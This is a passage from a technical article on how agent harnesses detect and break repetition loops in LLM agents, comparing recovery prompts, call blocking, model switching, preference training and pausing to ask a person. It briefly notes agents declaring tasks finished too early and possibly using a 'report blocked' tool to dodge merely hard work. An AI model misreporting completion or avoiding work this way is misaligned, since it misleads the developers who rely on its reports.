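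The evidence for listing earlier attempts is weaker. In the same researchers' experiments, a ledger of tried actions didn't help Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did no better with a structured trace of its past actions. Gemini looped in 64.4% of the runs with compression, compared with 47.1% under ordinary summaries, and its success rate fell from 54.7% to 46.3%. However, these were running lists of everything the agent had done. A recovery prompt can include only the attempts at the current obstacle and their outcomes, which may be easier to use.

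The prompt has to define what counts as a different step. An agent told only to try something else can rerun the same tests with `pytest -v tests`. The example therefore specifies a step that changes the code or gathers new information.

Finally, the agent needs a way to report that it is blocked. Some puzzles in the joint testing exercise needed a file that the machine couldn't reach, and no change of approach could fix that. If the agent can only try again or submit an answer, telling it not to try again pushes it towards submitting a bad answer. After Qwen3-8B was trained not to repeat itself, it declared its tasks finished much more often. A separate tool such as `report_blocked` lets the harness distinguish a blocked agent from one that believes it has finished. The agent may also use the tool to avoid work that is only hard, so the developer should check how often its reports are right.

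### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, described a method called verbal reinforcement learning well before the current coding agents. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong, and the prompt for its next attempt includes that note. One cue for writing the note was an action that kept producing the same response.

Unlike the message above, a reflection is written by the model. This can help when the harness can detect only that the agent is repeating itself, but the model can identify why. A reflection can also fail for the same reason as the original plan. The coding agent already writes at every step that it will correct the date format, then doesn't do it, and a reflection may just produce the same plan again.

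Reflexion also restarts the task after the reflection, so the agent reads its note at the start of a new transcript. A recovery prompt in the middle of a run comes after the agent has already repeated the exchange it is supposed to end several times. Restarting is easy in a test environment. The coding agent could also restart by restoring the original files, but an agent that has already sent emails or placed orders can't return to its starting point.

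### Reminders in two harnesses

The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* sends a reminder when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments five times in a row. The reminder has two versions, because an agent repeating a failing call needs different advice from one repeating a successful call.

If the calls keep failing, the model gets a reminder that repeating the call won't work and that it should read the error, then try another command, inspect more context or reconsider its plan. If the calls succeed, the reminder is that the model already has the result and should move on to the next concrete step. Both versions include the tool's name and the number of calls but not the arguments or the result, so the model has to find the error in the record.

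This harness reports a shell command as failed if its exit code isn't zero, so a failing test run counts as a failed command. The coding agent would therefore get the first version at step 14. If it kept going, the harness would end the run at the eighth identical failure, at step 17.

The second version has two weaknesses. Its statement that the agent isn't making progress may be false for an agent polling a build server, which gets the message at the fifth "pending". Also, the harness sends only one reminder per streak and ends only failing streaks early, so an agent that keeps reading the same file will get one message and can then continue to the 300-step limit.

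The study doesn't show whether the reminders work. All 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness settings it compared used the same stuck detection, so there are no runs without it for comparison. The instructions at the start of every run also told the model to fix its input after an error instead of retrying the same call, and an agent that triggers the failure reminder has already ignored that advice four times.

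Gemini CLI used to stop at the first detection. It now first sends the model a corrective message that begins "System: Potential loop detected" and names the kind of repetition, such as a repeated tool call. According to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which copies this design, the message tells the model to take a step back, and the program stops the run only at the second detection.

The word "potential" is sensible because the detector can be wrong. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, the user LyalinDotCom reported getting the warning when a search through a large directory was merely slow. After a false alarm like this, the agent can carry on if the first response is a message, but if it is a stop, the user has to restart a run that had nothing wrong with it.

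According to a comment in koda_core's code, a second detection means that the model ignored the feedback. That is reasonable if the same call recurs immediately, but in a run of 200 steps, the agent may leave one loop at step 14 and enter an unrelated one at step 150. A harness can distinguish these cases by storing the fingerprint that triggered the first alarm, or by discarding that alarm once the task has clearly advanced.

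### A large gain with several causes

The most encouraging figures come from a comparison in which recovery prompts were only one part of the change. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the same model on the same coding tasks under two configurations of a harness called Yuj. The control showed the model its full history and ended the run when that history no longer fitted in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The treatment added three things:

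- It shortened older tool results once the estimated request reached half the window, keeping the four newest results whole and the beginning and end of the others.
- It checked the record for fixed patterns, such as a command that fails again in the same way or repeated reading without an edit, and responded with a message to change approach.
- It corrected or blocked certain troublesome commands, for instance by putting a test command into the expected form.

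In one run that Lewis describes, the detector found that the agent had repeated a call from seven turns earlier with the same arguments and had not yet written to a source file. The harness then prompted the agent to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

The main test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The window was small, at 20,480 tokens, and each attempt could take up to 480 seconds. Each repair was supposed to make certain failing tests pass, and Lewis measured the share that did. The average share rose from 28% under the control to 49% under the treatment, and the number of fully solved tasks rose from 43 to 72. The model solved 34 tasks only under the treatment and five only under the control.

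The detector found a problem in only 45 of its 2,193 checks. The harness responded in 31 of the 169 runs, while shortening took effect in 140. Even if all 31 runs were among the 34 tasks that only the treatment solved, at least three of those tasks would need another explanation. The counts don't show how many of the 31 were among them, so the messages could account for most of the gain or none of it.

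A second comparison on the same tasks, with a window about twice as large, suggests that their share was small:

| | Window of 20,480 tokens | Window of 43,008 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Target tests repaired | 28% → 49% | 54% → 60% |
| Tasks solved | 43 → 72 | 76 → 87 |
| Runs with shortened results | 140 | 107 |
| Runs with command safeguards | 117 | 150 |
| Runs with a detector response | 31 | 36 |

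With the larger window, the detector responses and the safeguards reached more runs than before, but the gain was much smaller. Only shortening became less common as the gain shrank. At 262,144 tokens, where the history almost never filled the window, the control solved 102 tasks and the treatment 101. This pattern is consistent with the treatment helping mainly by letting runs continue when they would otherwise have run out of space in the window. In the small-window test, the treatment runs took 6,517 turns in total, compared with 3,280 for the control runs.

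The evidence is indirect, because Lewis ran the comparisons one after another and made one attempt per task and configuration. The messages may have helped more in other tests. On SWE-bench Pro, another collection of software tasks, the harness responded to the detector in 153 of 316 runs, and the number of solved tasks rose from 31 to 72. On FeatureBench, the share of repaired tests rose from 24% to 31% even with the widest window, although that comparison used an older treatment and a later, corrected control. Lewis proposes settling the question by keeping the shortening and the safeguards fixed and varying only whether the model receives the detector's message.

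### Reminders tested separately

Chen and colleagues tested such messages in isolation, using Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks with summarised history. When a detector found the agent stuck, the harness either had the model criticise its own approach before acting, in the style of Reflexion, or sent it a plain reminder.

| Response to a stuck agent | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
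| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Reflection | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |

Neither message made a noticeable difference. But the loop rate is a poor measure of their effect, because the message comes only after a repeat has marked the run as looping. The rate would have stayed about the same even if every message had ended the loop at once. In a further variant, the harness ended the run as soon as the detector fired, and the loop rate was again exactly 57.3%.

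The number of steps is more informative. Looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average, so a message that worked should have saved several useless steps in many of them. But the average run was only 0.38 steps shorter with reflection and 0.15 steps shorter with the reminder. Agents could have used the saved steps for other work, but then they should have completed more tasks, and they didn't.

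These results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers tested each message once on each of the 300 tasks, so a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The test could therefore have missed a gain of three or four points.

A message was also unlikely to raise this model's success rate much, since training away almost all of its loops had barely done so. The test is therefore better evidence about whether the model changes its behaviour when told to than about how much a change would help.

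Ending the run when the detector fired lowered success to 21.7%. If that drop is more than chance, about ten of the 300 runs would have succeeded without help after the detector fired. So a developer who finds in the logs that 20% of agents recovered after a reminder can't credit the reminder with all of those recoveries.

### Why an agent can ignore a reminder

A reminder mostly repeats information already in the model's request. The coding agent's last four test runs are at the end of its record, directly above the reminder. Missing information can't explain why a model repeats a call that is still in its request, as Qwen3-8B often did.

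The message can still add three things to the record. It puts the fact that the agent is repeating a call closer to the point of decision, which should help an agent that repeats a call from twenty steps ago more than one that repeats its last call. It states that fact more plainly, though the wording of the record had little effect on Qwen3-8B. It also tells the agent to do something else.

An instruction of this kind works only if the model can pick a better action. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the repeated action and to the action that later ended the loop. The second was higher at 49.6% of the points, no better than chance. Telling such a model that the old action is useless doesn't necessarily make the right one more likely. The agent may then switch to another useless action and remain stalled, even though it has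 stopped looping.

This is a reason to put concrete options in the message. "Find out where the test gets this date" gives the coding agent something to do, whereas "reconsider your approach" leaves it with the same choice it has just got wrong four times. But the harness can offer specific options only if it has some information about the task. A template can use the tools the agent hasn't tried yet or the files named in the error. A model could also write the suggestion, but that would take an extra request.

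### Stronger models

The only separate test of these messages used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The messages would probably help a larger model more, because stronger models tend to follow instructions better and are more likely to know another way to solve the problem. Larger models may also benefit more from escaping loops, since Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, unlike the 8B model, solved clearly more tasks once training had removed most of their loops.

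Even a model as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro still loops. Chen and colleagues did not try reminders or reflection on the Gemini models.

According to the same comment in koda_core's code, Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, have no loop detection and trust the model. If that is correct, it only hints that strong models seldom need a reminder, because the developers may instead rely on users to interrupt a stalled run.

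A company that runs many agents could measure the effect directly. After the first alarm in each run, the harness would send the message in a randomly chosen half of the runs and nothing in the other half. Suppose 20% of the agents recover without a message and 30% recover with one. The company would then need about 290 alarms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the alarm goes off in 18% of runs, as it did in Lewis's small-window test, that takes about 3,200 runs. An agent should count as recovered only if its task advances, for example if another test passes, because it can stop repeating itself just by adding `-v` to the command.

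Without such a measurement, a developer has little reason to send the same message many times. One message adds almost no overhead, and a second can add information, such as that the agent has repeated the call since the first. If the task still hasn't advanced a few steps later, the harness needs to do something that doesn't depend on the model following advice, such as refusing the call or passing the task to another model.

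## Stronger automatic measures: blocking the call, changing strategy, switching models

If the coding agent reads the recovery prompt and still proposes the same test at step 14, more advice is unlikely to help, but the harness can act without a person. It can refuse the call, require a different kind of action, choose from several actions the model proposes, or give the next few steps to a stronger model. A developer who has the model's weights can also train it to repeat itself less.

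Some of these measures only remove the repeated action, leaving the agent to find a better one. Others also supply a better action, and these have improved success more in the experiments so far.

### Refusing the repeated call

A blocker stores the result of every call. When the model proposes a call that is already in the store, the harness returns the stored result with a warning instead of running the call again. At step 14 the coding agent would get the old date-format error at once. This saves a test run, which matters if the tests take ten minutes. It also prevents repeated side effects, so an agent that repeats a call to send an email sends only one email.

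Chen and colleagues tried a blocker on Qwen3-8B with summarised history. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the second figure counts calls that the blocker refused. Counting only calls that ran, it was 5.7%, slightly lower than after the training that the same researchers recommend. The other measurements show how little the blocker changed the agent's behaviour:

| | No measure | Blocker | Training | Both |
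|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop rate, calls that ran | 57.3% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Tasks with a proposed repeat | 69.8% | 71.3% | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Proposed repeats per task | 5.29 | 4.77 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Steps per task | 15.00 | 14.71 | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| Success | 25.1% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 27.7% |

With the blocker, the agent proposed repeated calls in as many tasks as before and solved no more tasks. It also used slightly more tokens (24,900 per task instead of 23,900), because the model still has to write each call before the harness can refuse it. A company that tracked only executed loops would wrongly conclude that the blocker had nearly solved the problem.

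The result is unsurprising because a refused call returns the same error that the agent would have got by running it. The only new information in the record is the warning, which is just another recovery prompt.

Blocking can also do more damage than a recovery prompt if the alarm is false. In the runs without a blocker, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new. A blocker that checks only the call and its arguments blocks these too and gives the agent an outdated result. If the coding agent edits the date function and reruns the test, it gets the error from before the edit and may undo a correct repair. An agent polling a build server would keep reading "pending" after the build had finished.

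Stored results therefore need to expire. For the coding agent, the harness can save each test result with a hash of the source files and refuse to rerun the test only while that hash stays the same. Calls that read something outside the harness's control, such as a build server or a web page, should be exempt from blocking or blocked only for a short time.

### Demanding a different kind of action

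*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a harness that requires a change of approach. It operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard, and it can also run code. Its Loop Breaker component runs after every action and has three tiers.

The first two tiers rely on counters. Let aₜ be the action at step t and oₜ the screen just before it. The counters are

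nᵃ = number of steps i in {t − 1, t} with aᵢ = aₜ and oᵢ₊₁ ≈ oᵢ

nᵒ = number of steps i in {t − 2, t − 1, t} with oᵢ ≈ oₜ

The first counts identical actions that had no visible effect, and the second counts how often the current screen has appeared in the last three steps.

- **Tier 1** applies when nᵃ reaches 2. The agent must use a different means of interaction, for instance a keyboard shortcut instead of a click.
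- **Tier 2** applies when nᵒ reaches 3. The agent must change its overall strategy, for instance by editing a file with a program instead of looking for the right menu.
- **Tier 3** uses a model as a judge. It reads the recent record after every action and answers "keep" or "switch". After "switch", the harness bans the repeated action and requires an alternative.

Suppose an agent clicks a greyed-out "Export" button twice. The record then contains three identical screens, one from before the first click and one from after each click. Under the published definitions, this triggers the first two tiers at the same time, although the design presents the second as a step up from the first. The second tier does add cases where the agent tries different buttons and none of them works. That tier misses an agent that alternates between two screens, which only the judge can catch.

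The Loop Breaker also has less force than the word "must" suggests. In the published prompts, the first two tiers are rules in the agent's instructions, and the third adds a directive to its next request. The judge may not suggest a specific action. The Loop Breaker is therefore closer to a strict recovery prompt than to a blocker, and it depends on a model that follows instructions well.

Han and colleagues tested it on the 361 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, with two models and three limits on the number of actions:

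| Model | Action limit | Success without Loop Breaker | Success with it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 49.30% | 43.15% | −6.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% | +4.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% | +1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 62.70% | 64.13% | +1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 69.67% | 71.11% | +1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% | +0.04 |

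With the Loop Breaker and a 100-action limit, the share of steps spent in loops fell from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's success hardly changed, which Han and colleagues explain by saying that it seldom loops and has enough actions to recover by itself. With only 15 actions, the Loop Breaker seems to have made Gemini 3 Flash complete about 22 fewer tasks. Changing approach also uses actions, so an agent that has to open a terminal and find a file may reach the limit before the new approach works.

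A success rate near 60% on 361 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The benefit was larger on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, where removing the Loop Breaker lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 60.4% to 52.6% at 50 actions and from 61.0% to 55.8% at 100.

The judge adds model calls, which a limit on actions doesn't count. On a subset of 60 OSWorld tasks, adding the Loop Breaker to a basic version of the system reduced the average number of actions from 16.8 to 14.3 but raised the average number of model calls from 28.4 to at least 41.5. A harness could avoid many of these calls by running the judge only every few steps, or only after one of the counters has started to rise.

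A change of strategy can also mean a new plan. In Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others, the directing agent regularly checks whether the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress. If it finds either, a stall counter goes up. Once the counter passes a limit, the directing agent reviews what went wrong and revises the plan. A single bad round doesn't trigger replanning, so false alarms are less likely. Replanning helps only if the plan was at fault. The coding agent already has the right plan, which is to correct the date format, but it never makes the edit.

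### Choosing from several proposed actions

Small models benefit less from being told to change. *CANDID* adapted the Loop Breaker as a baseline for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that developers can run locally. Success on OSWorld rose only from 35.31% to 36.98%. After the breaker's feedback, the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of attempted recoveries ended in failure. In one example, the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and its reflection merely restated that it should do so.

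The same model can often produce a better action if the harness asks for several. When a rule and then a model check agree that the agent is in a loop, the *CANDID* framework takes these steps:

1. It samples four candidate actions from the current state, at a higher temperature than usual.
2. It removes candidates that can't run, that declare the task finished or that match the loop, and merges duplicates.
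3. If one candidate is left, it runs that one. If several are left, the model chooses among them. If none is left, the original action goes ahead.

In one case, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, while another candidate action was to type the web address directly. When the agent was repeating itself, all four candidates were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in 8.4%. So the model can often produce an alternative, even though a single sample tends to return the old action. Unlike the Loop Breaker, the framework doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, because the harness removes the repeated action from the candidates.

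With this framework, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B reached a 38.80% success rate, but it also used a second module that checks claims to have finished. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B used only loop recovery, so its result is better evidence of how well loop recovery works. Its success rate rose from 32.82% to 34.84% with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over five runs, which is a small but real improvement. On the larger model, loop recovery alone greatly reduced loops, but some of those runs then failed because the agent declared success too early.

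Because the extra sampling was limited to suspected loops, it raised the larger model's execution time by only 10%, from 359 to 396 seconds per task. Sampling candidates at every step gave a success rate of 23.48%, much lower than with no intervention. A harness could apply the same method to the coding agent by asking for four next actions and discarding any that would rerun the tests before a file has changed.

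### Switching to a stronger model

If none of the model's candidate actions is good, the next action has to come from elsewhere. Switching models lets a stronger model choose it, usually for a short time because each of its steps costs more.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested such a switch with a rule they call LoopRoute. The default model in their experiments is Jev, a decision model that scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing any reasoning. It is fast and costs little to run, but it plans poorly. Before each action, the harness builds a key k from what the agent can observe, such as its location, the objects it carries and the actions available. It then looks up N(k, a), the number of times the agent has already carried out the proposed action a under that key, and intercepts the action if

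N(k, a) ≥ 2

The third attempt at the same action in the same situation never runs. Instead, a large language model takes over for at most two actions, and then Jev continues. Both models read the same record, so each can see what the other has done.

In one of the printed runs, the task was to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Jev had put the tomato in without cooling it first, and then got stuck:

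| Step | Model | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Jev | Closes the microwave | |
| 26 | Jev | Examines the microwave | It is closed |
| 27 | Jev | Proposes to examine it again | The harness intercepts |
| 27 | Large model | Opens the microwave | There is a tomato inside |
| 28 | Large model | Takes the tomato out | |

Jev had already examined the closed microwave once before opening it and closing it again, so the proposal at step 27 was its third to do so. The intercepted proposal didn't count as a step. The large model contributed two ordinary actions, one of which undid the mistake that Jev kept inspecting. With the tomato back in hand, Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, it looped until the 100-step limit.

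Yu and colleagues used three sets of text-based tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), finding objects with a map (MapReader) and preparing meals (TextWorld cooking). They paired Jev with each of seven large models. Two controls used the same rule but no large model. In the first, the harness replaced a repeated action with Jev's next-best choice. In the second, it removed all repeated actions from the list and ran Jev again.

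| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, next-best choice after a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, asked again after a repeat | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with brief help (mean of seven models) | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Large model throughout (mean of seven) | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

The controls separate the effect of removing a repeat from the effect of choosing a good replacement. On MapReader, Jev alone repeated an action beyond the limit 5,462 times. The controls reduced this to 42 and 37 and solved 62% of the tasks. With help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Jev still made 282 such repeats, but it solved 97% of the tasks because a competent model chose the next action.

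The timing of the help also seems to matter. In another comparison, a large model stepped in at random moments, about as often as it did under LoopRoute. Success on MapReader was 74% with random help and 99% with LoopRoute, and in cooking it was 75% with random help and 86% with LoopRoute. The random helper returned control after one action, compared with two under LoopRoute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

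Using the large model only for brief help, rather than throughout, cut the average cost per task by 71% on ALFWorld, 31% on MapReader and 46% in cooking. The models' response time also fell by 31% to 67%. Compared with using Jev alone, however, the average cost per task rose from $0.0074 to $0.0212 on ALFWorld, and about elevenfold on MapReader and in cooking. A developer who already uses an inexpensive model should therefore expect a higher bill as well as more completed tasks.

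The savings shrink when the default model is very weak. Laya, another decision model, solved none of the ALFWorld tasks alone and 95.5% of them with help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But this took 2,199 requests to the large model, compared with 230 when Jev was the default. On MapReader, Laya needed slightly more of these requests than the large model used working alone. A harness should count its model switches, because if a run needs one every few steps, using the stronger model from the start may be better.

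### Mistakes that a switch cannot undo

Cooking has a lower success rate because some actions can't be undone. An agent that ruins a required ingredient has lost the game, and it can do this without repeating itself. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 games when they made every decision. When they only helped Jev out of loops, each pair won 83. In each pairing, all 17 losses came after an irreversible action by Jev.

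Breaking loops can expose an agent to more irreversible mistakes. On its own, Jev lost three games through an irreversible action and ran out of steps in 43. When it took its next-best choice after each repeat, it ran out of steps in only 21 games but lost 13. Some games that would have stalled probably continued until Jev made a fatal move. A stalled coding agent wastes tokens, but once it leaves the loop, it may delete a file that the harness can't restore. The harness should therefore save a copy of the project before it breaks a loop automatically. It also needs a separate check for irreversible actions that runs even when the agent hasn't repeated itself.

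LoopRoute's results probably overstate what a coding agent would gain. The default models in its experiments choose from a list and do not reason in text, so switching to a large language model adds that ability. A coding agent already runs on a language model, and a stronger one may share its misunderstanding of the task. The key is also harder to build when the agent can type any command, though hashes of the source files could replace location and inventory. The rule would then intercept the coding agent at step 12, when it proposes the test for the third time with unchanged files, and a stronger model would have two steps to edit the function and run the test.

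### Training the model on its own loops

Blocking and switching leave the default model as it was, so it will loop again in the next run. Training can change that, but it requires access to the weights and has to happen before the run. The method in *DeLoop* builds the training data from the agent's own loops. Whenever a run contains a looping action, a program looks for the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. The two actions form a preference pair:

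- x is the history just before the looping action.
- y⁻, the rejected action, is the looping action.
- y⁺, the chosen action, is the later one that broke the loop.

In the run with the online servers, the rejected action is the repeated search and the chosen one is the call that marks the server as visited. The program needs only the calls and their results, not a record of whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

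Chen and colleagues then trained the model by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.05. The loss falls when the chosen action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Training reduced loops in every model that the researchers tried:

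| Model | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.00 → 4.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.51 → 5.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.15 → 14.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.28 → 8.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.54 → 8.82 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities, so a model can reduce it without becoming more likely to take the chosen action. This is largely what happened to Qwen3-8B. During training, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the chosen action also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. When returned to 250 points where it had looped, the trained model repeated the old action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6% before training. But it took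 the action that had originally broken the loop in 19.2% of cases, compared with 20.8% before.

The chosen action still matters. When the researchers replaced it with a random action from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%, compared with 5.7% for the real pairs. Some of the real pairs also train the model to stop. In one, the rejected action is a repeated search and the chosen action submits the answer 1. The miner would accept that pair even if the answer was wrong.

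An agent that does almost nothing will hardly ever loop. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 0.7%, but it took only 1.6 steps per task and its success dropped to 19.3%. Chen and colleagues express this limit as an inequality. If an agent can't tell repeats from new actions, and each action after the first compression has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, then an agent that makes at most ε repeats per task can take on average at most

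ε / δ

such actions. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, that is two actions. The agent can exceed this limit only by learning to recognise repeats.

Qwen3-8B did learn this to some extent. Among runs of 6 to 10 steps, the loop rate fell from 33.2% to 13.1%, so shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement. Among the calls it still repeated, the share that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. But these useful repeats also fell, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. The trained model lost few correct answers by stopping early. On 164 tasks where it answered within four steps on average, it was right in 30.1% of runs, the same rate as the untrained model after 13 steps, so the untrained model's extra steps, about ten per task, brought no gain in accuracy.

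Loop rates and success rates can also change independently. Training Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other kinds of task barely changed its loop rate on CodeGym, at 55.3%, but raised its success rate to 31.3%, the highest of any mixture tested. Combining those pairs with the CodeGym pairs gave a loop rate of 10.1% and a success rate of 30.3%. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the combined training cut the loop rate from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

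The larger models gained more, probably because they had lost more. Summarising the history had lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate by 8.9 points and Qwen3-32B's by 9.0 points, and training restored 7.2 and 7.1 of those points. For a model that can't solve the tasks, training against loops mainly reduces the resources it uses before failing.

### Combining the measures

OpenRouter's documentation describes four actions that developers can combine in one sequence: observe, block, escalate and stop. The developer sets a threshold for each action, and when a streak of repeats reaches several thresholds, the strongest of those actions takes effect. To escalate, the harness tells the model that it has detected a loop, runs one turn on a stronger model and then returns to the original one.

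Blocked calls also count as repeats, so an agent that keeps making them reaches the next threshold. If the developer sets no threshold for stopping, the agent can keep retrying the blocked call until some other limit ends the run. OpenRouter's program warns about this. It also warns if a weaker action has a higher threshold than a stronger one. For example, a block set at 8 repeats would never happen if the run stops at 6.

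A separate limit applies to the number of model switches in a conversation, even if the program pauses and resumes. Once the agent reaches it, the system falls back on the weaker actions. Developers can also change the response for a single tool, for instance by only observing a tool whose calls often repeat harmlessly. The documentation doesn't report how well any sequence works.

For the coding agent, a sequence after the failed recovery prompt could look like this:

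| Step | Proposed action | Response of the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The same test, no file changed | Returns the stored error without running the test |
| 15 | The same test, no file changed | Saves a copy of the project and switches to a stronger model |
| 15–16 | The stronger model edits the function and runs the test | Runs both actions |
| 17 | Depends on the new test result | Returns control to the original model |

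Blocking comes first here because it costs almost nothing and the harness can use the hash of the source files to confirm that the stored error is still correct. The harness for a web agent has no such check, so it should skip the block and sample several candidates or switch models. A false alarm then wastes some money but doesn't give the agent outdated information.

Like a recovery prompt, a model switch has worked only if the task advances. If the stronger model gets a new error, that error provides new information and the run can continue. If it hits the same error, or if the original model later returns to the same loop, one more switch may be worth trying. If that fails too, the task probably depends on information neither model can find in the project, such as which date format the developer wants, and the harness should pause the run and ask the developer.

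## Pausing the run and asking a person

The harness needs a rule for when to stop trying automatic measures and ask the developer. It can keep a stall counter, separate from the detector's count of repeats, that records how many alarms the detector has raised since the task last advanced. The harness uses this number to choose how strong its response should be.

### The procedure as a state machine

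A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state only when certain events occur:

```
state = RUNNING, stalls = 0

on progress:
    stalls = 0
    state = RUNNING

on stall:
    stalls = stalls + 1
    if stalls = 1: send a recovery prompt;       state = PROMPTED
    if stalls = 2: refuse the repeated call;     state = RESTRICTED
    if stalls = 3: switch models for two steps;  state = ASSISTED
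    if stalls = 4: save the run, ask a person;   state = PAUSED
    unless PAUSED, start a new trial of five steps

on answer:
    stalls = 0
    state = RUNNING, or ENDED if the person ends the run
```

For the coding agent, progress means that more of the required tests pass than at any earlier point in the run. Any of these events counts as a stall:

- The detector raises an alarm outside a trial.
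- During a trial, the agent proposes the stalled action again without having changed a file.
- A trial ends without progress.

The trial period gives each measure time to work. If only repeated responses triggered the next measure, a run in which the agent stopped repeating itself but still made no progress would never move beyond the recovery prompt. Five steps is enough for a small repair, but an agent restructuring a large module may need thirty steps before another test passes.

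Suppose the coding agent's test reads the date 07/10/2026 in two places. The first check expects 7 October and the second expects 10 July. One of them must be wrong, but nothing in the project shows which.

| Step | What happens | Stalls | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The test gives the same error for the fourth time | 1 | Recovery prompt |
| 14 | The agent proposes the same test | 2 | Stored error |
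| 15 | The agent proposes the same test again | 3 | Model switch |
| 15–16 | The stronger model reads the day first, and the second check fails | 3 | |
| 17–18 | The original model reads the month first, and the first check fails | 3 | |
| 19–20 | It reads the day first again, and the second check fails again | 4 | Pause |

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, has the agent ask for a person earlier, as soon as it enters a loop or exceeds its maximum number of steps. The limit of four stalls here is only an example, since the right number depends on how disruptive an interruption would be.

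### When the counter resets

A simple rule is to reset the stall counter whenever the agent does something different. Suppose the coding agent runs the test four times, lists the files in a folder, and keeps repeating this cycle. If the detector looks for four identical steps in a row, it raises alarms at steps 13, 18, 23 and so on. Each listing resets the counter to zero, so the harness treats every alarm as the first. By the time the run reaches its cap at step 100, the harness has sent 18 recovery prompts and tried nothing stronger.

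In the harness from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, any different call ends a streak. An agent that keeps making five identical failing calls and then a different one would get a reminder each time but never reach the limit of eight.

Resetting the counter when a source file changes works no better. That rule is reasonable for the detector's count of repeats, but in steps 15 to 20 the agent edits the file three times while switching between two versions, and it could keep resetting the counter this way forever.

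If the counter never resets, long runs can pause to ask a person about problems the agent has already solved. Suppose an agent stalls once every 25 steps on average, independently each time, and always recovers after the recovery prompt. With a limit of four stalls, 14% of its 50-step runs would end in a pause, compared with 96% of its 200-step runs.

Resetting the counter only on progress avoids both faults, as long as progress means a new best result. If any rise in the number of passing tests counted as progress, an agent could repeatedly reset the counter by breaking a test and repairing it.

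For tasks without such a measure, the harness can lower the counter by one after every 20 steps without an alarm. The agent that lists a folder between its test runs triggers an alarm every five steps, so its counter still reaches the limit. If an agent stalls only about every 25 steps, its counter usually stays well below the limit.

A single success can justify a reset if it proves that the obstacle is gone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a different group from the DeLoop researchers, gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then broke something in the environment. To recognise a lost connection to the machine that runs the commands, they count consecutive failures:

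ℓⱼ = fⱼ · (ℓⱼ₋₁ + 1)

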